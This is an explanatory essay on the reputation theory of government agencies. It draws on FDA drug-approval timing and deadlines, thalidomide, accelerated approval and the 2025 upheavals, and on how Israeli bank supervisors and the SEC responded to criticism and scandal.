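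Pinchot's fees come closer to the strict definition, since western politicians protested and for a time could not stop him. But in 1907 Congress took away the president's power to create new forest reserves in six western states.

Carpenter also objects that many models of congressional control assume Congress creates an agency at the moment it assigns the task. He cites David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, who found that 79 percent of the laws that delegated authority between 1947 and 1992 gave it to existing agencies. Such agencies already have a record and allies when Congress decides what to delegate, so their reputations may influence the decision. However, Congress may also choose an existing agency because it expects obedience.

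### Reputation as a means or an end

In these cases reputation looks mainly like a means to autonomy, and autonomy like a means to policy goals. Pinchot wanted to regulate the forests, and Wiley wanted to get rid of adulterated food and drugs. Both used the authority they had won in ways that made them powerful enemies, which an official who valued a good name for its own sake might have avoided. But even these choices are ambiguous evidence, because prosecuting whiskey firms angered the Speaker but may have pleased the temperance campaigners who had helped to pass the law.

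An agency still needs its reputation after it wins a programme, because the groups that helped to pass the law can also defend the agency against attempts to weaken it, as Wiley's allies did repeatedly after 1906. Officials who care only about the programme may therefore still protect the agency's reputation every year, and their successors may come to value that reputation for its own sake. Carpenter's later work on the FDA describes officials who also seek the esteem of others. Miller, who had spent fifteen years there, thought its officials were more interested in new responsibilities and bigger budgets.

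All of these motives would lead an agency to publicize its successes. They lead to different behaviour when a programme requires an unpopular decision that brings in no money. Officials who use reputation as a means should be willing to lose some of it for the sake of the programme, while those who seek esteem or a larger budget have reason to avoid the decision.

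## Reputation and caution in drug approval

The FDA, which grew out of Wiley's bureau, often makes unpopular decisions. When a company applies to sell a new drug, the agency must either let patients take it or make them wait, and people may die either way.

### Two kinds of error

The FDA must declare a prescription drug safe and effective for its intended use before a company can sell it in the United States. *Deadly Overcaution*, a critique of the FDA from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, describes the three phases of human testing that the company generally completes first. Phase 1 looks for toxicity and side effects, usually in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 gives the drug to several hundred people to test whether it works, and phase 3 follows hundreds or thousands of people for several years.

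The company then applies to the FDA, whose physicians, statisticians and other scientists examine the results and may consult a committee of outside experts. The agency can approve the drug or tell the company why the evidence falls short. Carpenter (2004) points out in *Protection without Capture* that the agency never formally rejects a drug, because the company may always come back with more data.

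Reviewers can approve a bad drug or withhold a good one. Carpenter and Ting note that a body that awards grants can make the same two mistakes. With drugs, however, a bad approval is much easier to see than a delay. A patient whose liver fails after taking a new pill has a doctor who can report the case and a family that can go to a newspaper. If the FDA takes an extra year to approve a drug that prevents heart attacks, people go on having heart attacks, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved.

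A simple rule shows how this difference can affect decisions. Let p be the probability that a drug is bad, meaning that it would do more harm than good. L1 is the loss from approving a bad drug, and L2 is the loss from withholding a good one. Approval then has an expected loss of pL1, and refusal has an expected loss of (1 − p)L2. Approval is the better choice if pL1 < (1 − p)L2, which simplifies to:

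p < L2/(L1 + L2)

| Situation | L1 | L2 | Approve if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors cost the same | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Approving a bad drug hurts the agency's reputation nine times as much | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Patient groups triple the cost of withholding a good drug | 9 | 3 | 0.25 |

Suppose a drug has a 20 percent chance of being bad. An agency in the first or third situation would approve it, and one in the second would not. If approving a bad drug and rejecting a good one are equally bad for patients, the second agency is harming them to protect itself. But a bad drug might kill nine times as many people as a good one would save, and then 10 percent would be the right threshold for patients too. An agency's caution therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it cares about its reputation.

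### When to stop waiting

The threshold rule leaves out a third option, asking for more tests. Carpenter therefore models approval as a decision about when to stop waiting.

The regulator in his model wants to know a drug's danger, µ, the rate at which it would harm people. By time t, the harm that reviewers have observed in trials is:

X(t) = µt + σz(t)

Here z(t) is random, and σ measures how much chance affects the results. From experience with other drugs, the reviewers begin by expecting a danger of m, with variance s. Once they have observed a total harm of x, their best estimate of the danger is:

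(m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²)

The estimate averages what the reviewers expected and what they have observed, and the observations count for more as time passes. Suppose the reviewers expect a drug to harm 10 people a year and give that expectation as much weight as one year of trials. If x people are harmed in t years of trials, the estimate is (10 + x)/(1 + t). If the drug harms 6 people a year in the trials, the estimate falls to 8 after one year and to about 7.3 after two.

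Approving a drug also benefits the agency, because it satisfies people who want the drug. Carpenter assumes that this benefit depends on how many people have the disease, how much political pressure they and their allies apply, and how many drugs already treat the disease. Suppose the benefit is large enough to offset a danger of 8.5. After one year, the estimated danger is already below that figure, but further trials might still show that the drug is more dangerous than it looks.

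In the model, the agency can't repair an error by withdrawing the drug, because its audiences will conclude that approving it was a mistake. The agency therefore waits until the estimate is below 8.5 by some margin, which shrinks as the reviewers become more certain. If the margin is 1 after the first year, the agency keeps waiting, because the estimate of 8 is above the cutoff of 7.5. If the margin is 0.5 after the second year, the agency has reason to approve, because the estimate of 7.3 is below the new cutoff of 8.

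Very quick approvals are rare in this model, and some drugs are never approved or rejected. Pressure from patients shortens reviews. Firms that have submitted many drugs wait less than newcomers because the reviewers know more about them, and this familiarity can outweigh a somewhat poor safety record. The first drugs for a disease are approved faster than later ones, even if the later ones are better, because patients with no treatment press hardest.

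Most of these results would also hold for a regulator that cared only about patients, since it would dislike danger and value information too. But that regulator would see withdrawing a drug as a way to prevent further harm, whereas one that cares about its reputation would also see it as an admission of error, and so should be slower to approve a drug and more reluctant to withdraw it later.

### Thalidomide and three kinds of power

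In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. Under the law of the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so Kelsey kept objecting and asking for better evidence of safety. She did not know at first that thalidomide caused birth defects, which reports from Germany revealed in late 1961. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. By then the drug had harmed thousands of babies in other countries. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2010), Carpenter called Kelsey's refusal "the most vivid event in building" the FDA's reputation.

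Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) traces the FDA's influence mainly to its reputation. A former FDA employee, in a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, retells the book's account of how Kelsey became famous. Senator Estes Kefauver was struggling to pass a drug regulation bill that the FDA had helped write, and his subcommittee leaked her story to the *Washington Post*, which published it in July 1962. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August. In October Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to show that their drugs worked and gave the FDA more control over trials.

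The Competitive Enterprise Institute objects that thalidomide was a problem of safety, not effectiveness, and that the FDA had kept the drug off the US market under powers it had held since 1938. This is a fair criticism of the case for the new law, and it also supports Carpenter's view that the agency and its allies used the crisis to pass a bill they already wanted.

Thalidomide raised L1, because anyone who approved a similar drug would now be compared with Kelsey. It also showed that an official could win praise for waiting. Such praise is rare because people usually can't learn whether a drug is harmful if it stays off the market, but in this case there was evidence from other countries. Officials could not expect similar praise for approving drugs quickly. A commentary quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* concluded from the honours given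 to Kelsey that officials would get no credit for lives saved by acting quickly.

The new law increased what Carpenter calls the FDA's gatekeeping power, its ability to keep a drug off the market. In *Science and Politics at the FDA* (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2010), he distinguishes this from directive power, the ability to order companies to do things such as meet manufacturing requirements, and conceptual power, the ability to shape the vocabulary and methods of medicine. For instance, the FDA established the three phases of clinical trials, and regulators around the world copied them.

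The FDA's gatekeeping power affects companies even when the agency does nothing. A company may abandon a promising drug in phase 2 because it expects a refusal, and the press seldom reports that decision. Patients who would have benefited from the drug may never learn that it existed. Studies of review times also omit these cases, because the company never applied.

### The AIDS protests

Between 1980 and 1992, the FDA took about 2.5 years on average to review and approve a new drug, according to Olson (2002). Economists had long complained of a "drug lag", in which new medicines reached Europeans before Americans. Carpenter argues that cancer and AIDS patients had a much greater effect on the FDA than the economists did, because the patients attacked its moral reputation.

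In October 1988, activists from ACT UP blocked the FDA's headquarters near Washington. They made the harm from delay visible, because dying patients could explain on television which drugs they were waiting for. During these years the agency gave patients without alternatives access to experimental drugs. It also began to approve some drugs on the basis of fewer trials or of surrogate endpoints, measurements such as an immune-cell count that may predict whether a patient will benefit.

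In the threshold rule, the protests correspond to an increase in L2, like the one that raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.25. But L2 was already higher for AIDS than for most diseases, because patients without treatment were likely to die soon. A regulator with no interest in its reputation would also have accepted more risk on their behalf. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in March 1987, the same month activists founded ACT UP, so ACT UP's protests can't explain that decision. Other patients and doctors had been pressing for a treatment, but the medical need was also obvious.

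A better test compares diseases that are equally serious but whose patients are not equally well organized. Carpenter attempted this in "Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval" (2002), a statistical study of how long 450 drugs spent under review between 1977 and 2000. He controlled for how deadly each disease was, how often it put people in hospital and how many staff the FDA had. Approval came sooner when newspapers and television covered the disease more and when its richest patient organization had more money. The number of organizations also mattered, though the effect of each additional one varied.

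This is better evidence than the AIDS case because a patient organization's wealth should not matter if officials respond only to medical need. Still, a rich organization may pay for research that makes a drug easier to evaluate, and journalists may write more about a disease when a good treatment is close. The results also don't isolate the effect of reputation. Officials might respond to well-organized patients because those patients can complain to the legislators who set the agency's budget.

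### Deadlines and drug safety

In 1992 Congress gave the FDA another reason to avoid delay. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay for part of the agency's work, and in return it promises to decide on most applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. For other drugs it was twelve months at first and ten after 1997. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

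If the FDA missed too many deadlines, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees. But Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that missing any single deadline hurts the agency's reputation, because investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to criticize it. Before 1992, these groups had no deadline after which they could call a drug late.

In March 2008 Carpenter and two medical researchers, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved shortly before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. Of the drugs approved shortly before their deadlines, 14 percent were later withdrawn for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, compared with 3 percent of the others. According to CTV News, the drugs approved close to the deadline included the painkiller Vioxx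 and the diabetes drug Rezulin.

The FDA objected that it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In July, Carpenter published corrected figures, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. He admitted that his team had left out four or five warnings, but said many were also missing from the FDA's records.

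The correction reduced the ratio to three, from almost five. The percentages also correspond to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few cases could change the result noticeably. 88 of 314 drugs is far from the "vast majority" that Throckmorton described, so the two sides probably counted approvals differently.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used a larger dataset, first examining the timing of 1,034 approvals from 1950 to 2008. Once the deadlines existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to gain approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen about twelvefold. Priority drugs reviewed before the deadlines showed no sixth-month peak. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under the first deadline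 and in the tenth after Congress shortened it. The shift is hard to explain unless the deadline caused the peak.

The evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, after the researchers controlled for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found errors in this dataset too and argued that the study had left out obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected the data and controlled for such differences, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had an interest in the answer, as did Carpenter, who had an earlier result to defend.

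The link could arise without rushing if difficult drugs both take longer to review and cause more trouble later. This explanation is less convincing because many difficult drugs should run past the deadline, and those were in the comparison group.

Even if reviewers did rush, they may not have been thinking of the agency's reputation. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found surges of approvals in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6 percent of approvals came in December, more than twice a month's normal share. The drugs approved in these surges also had more safety problems. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators were finishing pending applications to meet internal targets. Neither American user fees nor protests by patients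 can explain a pattern that appears in several countries.

A very cautious agency could also meet its deadlines by refusing more drugs. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief in 2008, pointed out that her staff could refuse a drug if they doubted its safety. Carpenter and colleagues left unapproved drugs out of their study, partly because the FDA did not provide consistent data on them. Their results show that deadlines brought some approvals forward, but not whether the deadlines also produced a rush of refusals.

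### Capture, duty and sincere caution

Several studies have found that the FDA approves the drugs of larger companies faster, but this is weak evidence for capture theory, the idea that companies control the agencies that regulate them. The economist George Stigler advised researchers to infer the real purpose of a regulation from who gains by it, which would make the faster approvals a sign of capture. But large companies also submit more drugs, and in Carpenter's model that alone shortens their reviews.

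The FDA's history up to the 1990s also doesn't fit the theory that industry captured the agency, since drug companies and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of its growing powers. User fees, which drug companies pay, have made capture more plausible. In 2008 they paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. Carpenter, who denied that the agency had been a servant of industry, favoured keeping the fees but ending the agreement that tied them to the agency's performance. The deadline studies can't settle whether the agency was captured, because deadlines benefit both companies and patients, and officials could have been trying to satisfy either group.

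Legal duty explains some of the caution more simply than reputation does. The 1962 law gave reviewers another question to answer, so reviews would have taken longer even if Kelsey's example had not influenced them. Carpenter himself attributes much of what looks like bureaucratic resistance to officials' worries about their legal obligations. But the same law applied to every disease in his 2002 study, so it does not explain why press coverage would matter.

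Sincere caution is harder to rule out. Doctors who review drugs may hate the thought of harming patients, and may find it easier to imagine someone injured by a pill than someone who never received it. They would then act much as if they were protecting the agency's reputation. They might even respond to press coverage, if stories about waiting patients make the harm caused by delay more vivid.

The reviewer in Asterisk joined the FDA in 2008, while colleagues were preparing their response to Carpenter's deadline study. The reviewer recalls that staff were well aware they needed to restore public trust after Vioxx, which had caused heart attacks and strokes. This shows that officials thought about reputation, but not how often that concern changed a decision they would otherwise have made on medical grounds.

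### Accelerated approval and the crisis of 2025

In 1992 the FDA formalised one of its responses to AIDS as a programme called accelerated approval. The agency can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint if the company agrees to confirm the benefit in later trials. If those trials fail, the FDA can withdraw the drug. In Carpenter's model, this should make waiting less valuable if withdrawing a drug does little harm to the agency's reputation. But withdrawal can also be difficult because patients who already take the drug may fight to keep it.

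Some of these approvals went against expert advice. In 2016 Woodcock overruled her staff and approved Exondys for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, despite limited evidence that it helped. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced protein deposits in the brain, although the agency's outside advisers had overwhelmingly rejected the evidence that it slowed the disease. Three advisers resigned, and the manufacturer, Biogen, gave up the drug in 2024. In late 2022 Congress let the FDA require companies to start confirmatory trials before approval.

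Pressure from patients who had few alternatives can explain both decisions. But both also hurt the agency's standing among scientists, and Carpenter's theory would have explained a refusal just as easily, as a defence of the agency's technical reputation. Anyone using the theory to predict such decisions would have to state beforehand which audience matters more.

Meanwhile, the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2006, two years after Vioxx left the market. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette in 2010 that the next five to ten years would be critical for public trust. The agency later authorized COVID-19 vaccines in record time, and one of the sharpest declines in its reputation followed. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which agencies earn their reputations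 by showing competence. The Asterisk reviewer blames a general collapse of trust in institutions, while a *New York Times* article blames years of missteps by the FDA itself.

In 2025 the FDA lost an estimated 15 percent of its employees to staff cuts, and many of its most experienced leaders left. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the new health secretary, openly distrusted the agency, and the FDA's political leaders overruled its staff. The office that reviews most drugs changed directors several times. One of them, the veteran cancer-drug regulator Richard Pazdur, announced his retirement about three weeks after his appointment.

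These events fit Carpenter's claim that a good reputation protects an agency from politicians, since the FDA's reputation had weakened before politicians intervened. But the administration also made deep cuts at other scientific agencies, including the National Institutes of Health, so the FDA's record may have mattered less than a general hostility to government experts.

The dispute over Elevidys, a gene therapy for the disease that Exondys treats, allows a closer test. Peter Marks, a senior FDA official, overruled reviewers to approve it in 2023 and widen its use in 2024. In 2025 two teenage patients died of liver failure after treatment. On 18 July the FDA asked the manufacturer, Sarepta, to stop all shipments. Families protested, and conservative commentators attacked Vinay Prasad, the official in charge. On 28 July the FDA allowed shipments to resume for patients who could still walk.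 Prasad left the agency that week and returned in August.

The FDA became stricter after visible deaths and more lenient after visible pressure, as the threshold rule predicts. However, the deaths were also new evidence about the drug's danger, and neither of the patients who died could walk. A regulator that cared only about patients might also have stopped shipments while it investigated, and then distinguished between patients who can walk and those who cannot.

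The FDA's treatment of other products is harder to reconcile with the theory. In June 2025 its commissioner, Marty Makary, announced vouchers for drugs that served national priorities and promised a decision on those drugs within one or two months. In February 2026 the vaccine maker Moderna announced that the FDA had refused to review its new flu vaccine, which uses the same mRNA technology as its COVID-19 vaccine. The agency objected that the trial had compared the vaccine with a standard flu shot rather than one of the stronger shots that doctors recommend for older people. About a week later it agreed to review the vaccine.

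The objection to Moderna's trial had some scientific basis. But Kennedy had already cancelled government funding for mRNA vaccine projects, so his political priorities could also explain why the FDA was strict with this product while promising speed for others. Carpenter's model assumes the regulator decides when to stop waiting. If political leaders make that decision, their standing with their own supporters may matter more than the FDA's standing with doctors, patients and scientists.

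## How regulators manage several audiences

Drug companies, patients and doctors all judge the FDA, and a decision that pleases one group may alarm another. Bank supervisors have the same difficulty. In Israel, a department of the central bank supervises the banks. The Bank of Israel says the law requires this department to protect depositors' money, keep the banking system orderly and protect the banks' customers. These duties can conflict, and *Regulation in Israel* gives bank fees as an example.

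Suppose a consumer group complains that the supervisor lets banks overcharge, while the banks complain that its rules on fees are already too strict. If the supervisor replies that fees are reasonable, the consumer group will take this as proof that it is lax. If it promises a cap, the banks will say that it is cutting the profits that protect depositors from losses. It can't promise a cap to one side and freedom to the other, because each will read in the newspapers what it told the other.

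A regulator can, however, mention both concerns at once. Israel's competition authority declared the five largest banking groups a "concentration group" and issued directives about deposits. The Bank of Israel responded that it had long promoted competition and strengthened customers' position, while safeguarding deposits and the stability of the banks. Few people could object to that response, but customers and banks can't learn from it what the Bank of Israel will do when the two aims conflict.

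### Silence, admission and denial

A regulator can also stay silent. *Organizational Reputation, Regulatory Talk, and Strategic Silence* (Maor, Gilad and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2013) analyses how the Israeli supervisor responded between 1998 and mid-2009 to publicly expressed opinions about its work. The supervisor tended to keep silent about work for which it had a strong reputation and about matters outside its jurisdiction, and to answer criticism of core work for which its reputation was weaker or still forming.

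The supervisor did not talk most about what it did best, possibly because replying to an accusation also spreads it. Suppose 10,000 people hear an accusation, and a reply would bring it to 30,000. If the regulator has a strong reputation, perhaps 2 percent of those who hear the accusation would believe it without a reply and 1 percent with one, so replying would raise the number of believers from 200 to 300. If its reputation is weaker, those shares might be 40 percent and 10 percent, and replying would reduce the number of believers from 4,000 to 3,000. The regulator should therefore reply only in the second case.

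To keep silent, an agency must control its public statements centrally, write rules about when staff may not speak, and be ready to punish staff who break them, as Maor explains in *Taking Stock*, a review of this research.

Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom (2015), in *Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication*, extended the period to 1996–2012 and examined what the supervisor said when it did reply. Their regression estimated how a complaint's content changes the odds of each kind of response. When critics called regulation too lenient, the supervisor was more likely to admit a problem but mostly blamed someone else. It was more likely to deny the charge when critics called regulation excessive.

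The public relies on a bank supervisor to restrain banks, so an accusation that it is too lenient threatens its claim to be useful. If the supervisor admits the problem but blames others, it acknowledges the customers' grievance without conceding that it failed. An accusation that it is too strict is less dangerous, and denying it does little harm to the supervisor's standing with customers.

But accusations of laxity may also be harder to deny than accusations of excess. A customer who complains of laxity can often point to a fee or a loss, while a bank that complains of excess is usually disputing a judgment. An honest supervisor with no interest in its reputation might therefore give the same answers as one protecting its reputation. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare equally well-documented complaints.

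Some of the complaints about laxity were probably justified. In 2019 Lincoln Daily News reported that a special committee on bank lending to heavily indebted Israeli tycoons had criticized all of the country's financial regulators. The committee was harshest about the banking supervisor, which it called a "captive regulator" that did not deter the banks. The committee examined loans rather than public statements, so its report doesn't show which of the supervisor's earlier replies were misleading.

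### When criticism changes the work

An agency can more easily respond to criticism with action when nearly all its critics make the same complaint. Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013), in *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, studied two FDA divisions that send warning letters to companies suspected of breaking the rules on drugs. Drug reviewers can be blamed for acting too quickly or too slowly, but nearly all criticism of these two divisions was that they enforced too little. The divisions decided on warning letters more quickly when press coverage of the FDA's work for consumers became more critical, and more slowly when it became more positive. The effect varied with how prominent the coverage was.

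Critical coverage often follows the discovery of real harm, which would also lead a conscientious official to act faster. A better test would compare equally urgent cases that happened to arrive in weeks of good and bad coverage.

Negative media coverage can lead an agency to do more or less, depending on its current output. *Responsive Change* (Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2016) examined how Australia's main agency for delivering social benefits fought welfare fraud. When one of the agency's outputs was below average, negative coverage led to an increase the following year. When the output was about average, coverage had no such effect, and when it was above average, coverage led to a decrease.

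This makes sense if the agency wanted to look neither idle nor overzealous. More action against fraud pleases taxpayers who suspect cheating but alarms claimants who fear false accusations. Chance could produce a similar pattern, because an unusually high or low figure tends to be followed by one closer to the average. But chance alone would have this effect regardless of press coverage, so comparing low years with bad coverage to low years without it would help separate the two explanations.

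Criticism may even influence scientific findings. *Organizational reputation and risk regulation* (Rimkutė, 2018) uses reputation theory to explain why the European Food Safety Authority and its French counterpart, ANSES, reached different conclusions about the risks of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and the linings of food cans. In 2013 ANSES warned that exposure during pregnancy could harm the unborn child, but in 2015 the European authority concluded that ordinary exposure posed no health risk.

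An agency whose main audience is a worried national public may have more to fear from missing a danger than one that must satisfy many governments and their scientists. But scientists can also disagree about a chemical for purely scientific reasons. In 2023 the European authority cut its estimate of the chemical's safe daily intake by a factor of 20,000, citing newer studies. To attribute the original disagreement to reputation, one would need to show that the two agencies treated the same evidence differently, and that the difference matched the threats to their reputations.

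Roger Genet, the head of ANSES, wrote to the journal about the article in a letter titled *Regarding the publication of Dovilé Rimkute, Organizational reputation and risk regulation* (2019). Reputation theory implies that an agency will respond when someone questions what influences its science, but any scientist might want to discuss an article about his own work.

### Accountability in front of an audience

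The usual theory of accountability assumes that an overseer knows less than the agency and demands reports to find out whether the agency is departing from its instructions. The theory therefore predicts that the agency will reveal as little as it can and that the overseer will be eager to learn more.

Yet Busuioc and Lodge (2016), in *The Reputational Basis of Public Accountability*, cite studies that found the reverse. Some agencies volunteer more information than the law requires, while the bodies meant to question them show little interest. Busuioc and Lodge argue that both sides care mainly about how they look to their own audiences. An agency takes a reporting duty seriously if the report lets it show competence at its core work, and an overseer takes it seriously if people will notice that it asked.

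Suppose the city council requires the restaurant inspectorate to report each year on the kitchens it has closed and on its offices' energy use. The inspectorate will probably prepare the first report carefully and send the second late. Council members may read neither until forty people fall ill at a wedding, when every member will want to question the director on television. *Reputation and accountability relationships* (2016), a companion article, describes reputation as a filter on the demands outsiders make, with the outcome depending on how much each side has invested. If only the inspectorate cares about the closures, it will write a thorough report that the council doesn't read.

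Busuioc and Lodge also predict what an agency will emphasize when it gives an account of itself:

- If its work is morally controversial and people dispute its results, it will stress that it followed the correct procedure.
- If nobody can observe how well it performs, it will stress its moral purpose.
- If it has highly trained staff but little evidence of results, it will stress their training.

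The overseers' neglect may have a simpler explanation, which is that council members have many agencies to watch and too little time. But that doesn't explain why agencies volunteer reports that nobody demanded. Nor does it give a reason for attendance to rise when a hearing moves from a committee room to live television, as Busuioc and Lodge would expect.

This account also helps explain why demands for accountability can make an agency worse at its job. Busuioc and Lodge cite research in which hospitals manipulated their statistics and organizations moved resources to meet a target at the expense of the target's purpose. A hospital that must report how many patients wait more than four hours can lower the published figure by hiring more doctors, but it can also lower it without helping patients, by starting the clock later.

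### A scandal at the SEC

An agency earns a reputation by doing good work that people notice, whereas managing appearances means changing what people notice. Agencies usually do both at once, so it is hard to tell which one an agency is pursuing, but a scandal in 2010 partly separated the two.

That April, the inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, revealed that 33 employees and contractors had regularly viewed pornography at work. They were less than 1 percent of the workforce, and their conduct did not obviously affect their offices' ability to investigate fraud. But the country was still recovering from the financial crisis, and a member of Congress accused senior officials of spending more time on pornography than on preventing the collapse.

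James Blann and Roger White describe the consequences in *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). At first only people inside the government knew which offices the offenders worked in. In March 2011 a judge ordered the SEC to disclose the offices, and it named its headquarters and six of its eleven regional offices. Blann and White compared those six regional offices with the other five from 2008 to 2013, so events that affected the whole agency, such as new laws or budget changes, could not explain the difference.

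The six offices opened about 145 percent more investigations of public companies in the quarter when the scandal broke, and did so again in the quarter after the judge's order. A typical office went from about two new investigations per quarter to about five. Across the six offices, this was about 18 additional investigations each time, few enough that one unusual office could noticeably affect the result. Each surge lasted roughly one quarter.

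If these companies deserved investigation, the offices should have investigated at that rate before the scandal and continued afterwards. If they did not, the SEC repaired its image at their expense. Blann and White cite earlier research which found that a company's shares typically fall by about 10 percent when an investigation becomes known. The SEC did not fire any of the offenders, although discipline would have addressed the misconduct more directly.

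Some of the additional work was real. The SEC also published more of the accounting enforcement releases it reserves for serious cases. These usually conclude years-long investigations, so they could not have come from the newly opened ones. The offices had apparently sped up existing cases, but Blann and White can't tell whether staff worked harder or just chose a convenient time to finish.

The number of investigations each office opened was confidential, but the SEC's leaders could see it, and Congress could put pressure on those leaders. Headquarters also began more investigations of its own, but only of companies in the six offices' regions. Its leaders had probably lost some confidence in those offices. Headquarters had employed some of the offenders too, but merely wanting to improve its own record would not explain why it concentrated on those regions.

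Job applicants learned which offices were involved only when the SEC named them. Staffing at the six offices then fell by about 5.5 percent, as fewer people joined and more left.

Agencies can also change people's beliefs through words alone. *Managing bureaucratic reputation in the face of crises* tested this in vignette experiments, in which US adults reacted to short descriptions of a situation. The way an agency communicated during a crisis influenced their responses. People who deal with an agency every week may be harder to persuade than those who know it only from such a description, because they can judge its work for themselves.

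### The director's name or the agency's

Individuals decided to open the investigations in the SEC surge. The directors of the six offices answered to leaders who could see the figures and might replace them. The directors could have ordered more investigations to save their own jobs, without caring what anyone thought of the SEC. Reputation theory often treats protecting one's job and protecting the agency's reputation as the same motive, and Maor lists the effect of an agency head's personal reputation as a question for future research.

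In a related example from Busuioc and Lodge, prison guards gain a good reputation by preventing escapes, psychologists by rehabilitating prisoners, and finance officers by saving money. A prison that cuts its psychologists to hire more guards may be protecting its reputation, or its governor may favour guards because he or she used to be one.

A change of director can show whether an agency's head is protecting her own reputation or the agency's. Suppose a new bank supervisor receives complaints about decisions made before and after she took office. If she is protecting her own reputation, she should readily admit her predecessor's mistakes, because they don't reflect on her and admitting them makes her look candid. If she is protecting the agency's, she should defend old and new decisions about equally when the evidence against them is equally strong. Researchers could write down these predictions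 before she arrives and have people who don't know when the decisions were made rate the evidence.

The same test would be less clear at the SEC, because a director who arrived after the misconduct might also open more investigations for his own sake. He had no part in the misconduct, but his superiors would still judge him by what the office did next.

### Predicting silence in advance

The theory can also explain too much, because a reply to critics can be read as defending a reputation and silence as a sign that the reputation needs no defence. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the 10,000 people, the regulator's reputation is so poor that few people believe its denials, and a reply lowers the share who accept the accusation only from 40 to 35 percent. Silence leaves 4,000 believers, while a reply that brings the accusation to 30,000 people leaves 10,500. The regulator should therefore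 keep silent when its reputation is very bad as well as when it is very good.

Research on central banks has the same problem. In a study that Maor reviews, Manuela Moschella and Luca Pinto found that when the US Federal Reserve was more worried about having to reverse a policy, it talked more about credit easing and financial regulation, where its reputation was weak or new, and less about inflation, where its reputation was established. This agrees with the Israeli findings. But in *Noisy Politics, Quiet Technocrats*, Braun and Düsterhöft test the idea that central banks fall silent when the public disputes their core monetary policy. Such a dispute could weaken a bank's reputation in that area, and the Israeli findings would then lead us to expect the bank to say more.

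Both ideas can be right if a central bank loses more by being drawn into a political fight than a banking supervisor does. But researchers have to make that claim before looking at what the bank did, and they need a measure of reputation that doesn't depend on the bank's behaviour.

*A Multidimensional Reputation Barometer for Public Agencies* (Overman, Busuioc and Wood, 2020) presents a questionnaire that measures an agency's overall reputation and its components. The questionnaire was developed and checked for reliability through two surveys of 2,100 stakeholders of the European Chemicals Agency, which regulates chemicals in the European Union. These stakeholders cared about procedure and morality as well as performance.

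A similar survey could ask about each area of a regulator's work. Suppose stakeholders rate a bank supervisor at 8 out of 10 for keeping banks safe and at 5 for protecting customers. The theory then predicts that it will answer a smaller share of complaints about safety than of complaints about customer protection. If a bank fails and the safety rating falls to 4, the supervisor should start answering more of the safety complaints, and the prediction fails if it doesn't. The researchers would have to state beforehand how low a rating must be before replies no longer help and the supervisor stops answering again.

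Researchers would also have to choose whose ratings to use. Stakeholders who deal with a chemicals regulator know far more about it than most citizens do. Bank executives may admire a supervisor for the same leniency that the banks' customers resent. If researchers can choose the audience after seeing how the supervisor behaved, they will usually find one it seems to have been trying to please.

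## Careers and missions: what officials themselves want

The SEC's regional offices opened more investigations after the pornography scandal, perhaps because their directors wanted to protect their own jobs. Much of what looks like an agency's aim could come from officials who want to keep a post or win a better one, or from officials who care about the work itself. These two motives lead officials to want different things from their overseers.

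### Working hard to look talented

Civil servants seldom earn bonuses, but good results can win them a promotion or a job elsewhere. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this incentive in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). In his model, what a person produces in a year is:

output = talent + effort + noise

Noise stands for luck. Observers see only the output. At first nobody knows how talented the person is, including the person herself.

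Suppose that a new official will work for two years, and that her pay in the second year will match what employers then expect of her. After the first year, employers subtract the effort they assume she made. If the remainder is higher or lower than they expected, they put part of the surprise down to talent and the rest to luck. The share they put down to talent is:

w = variance of talent / (variance of talent + variance of noise)

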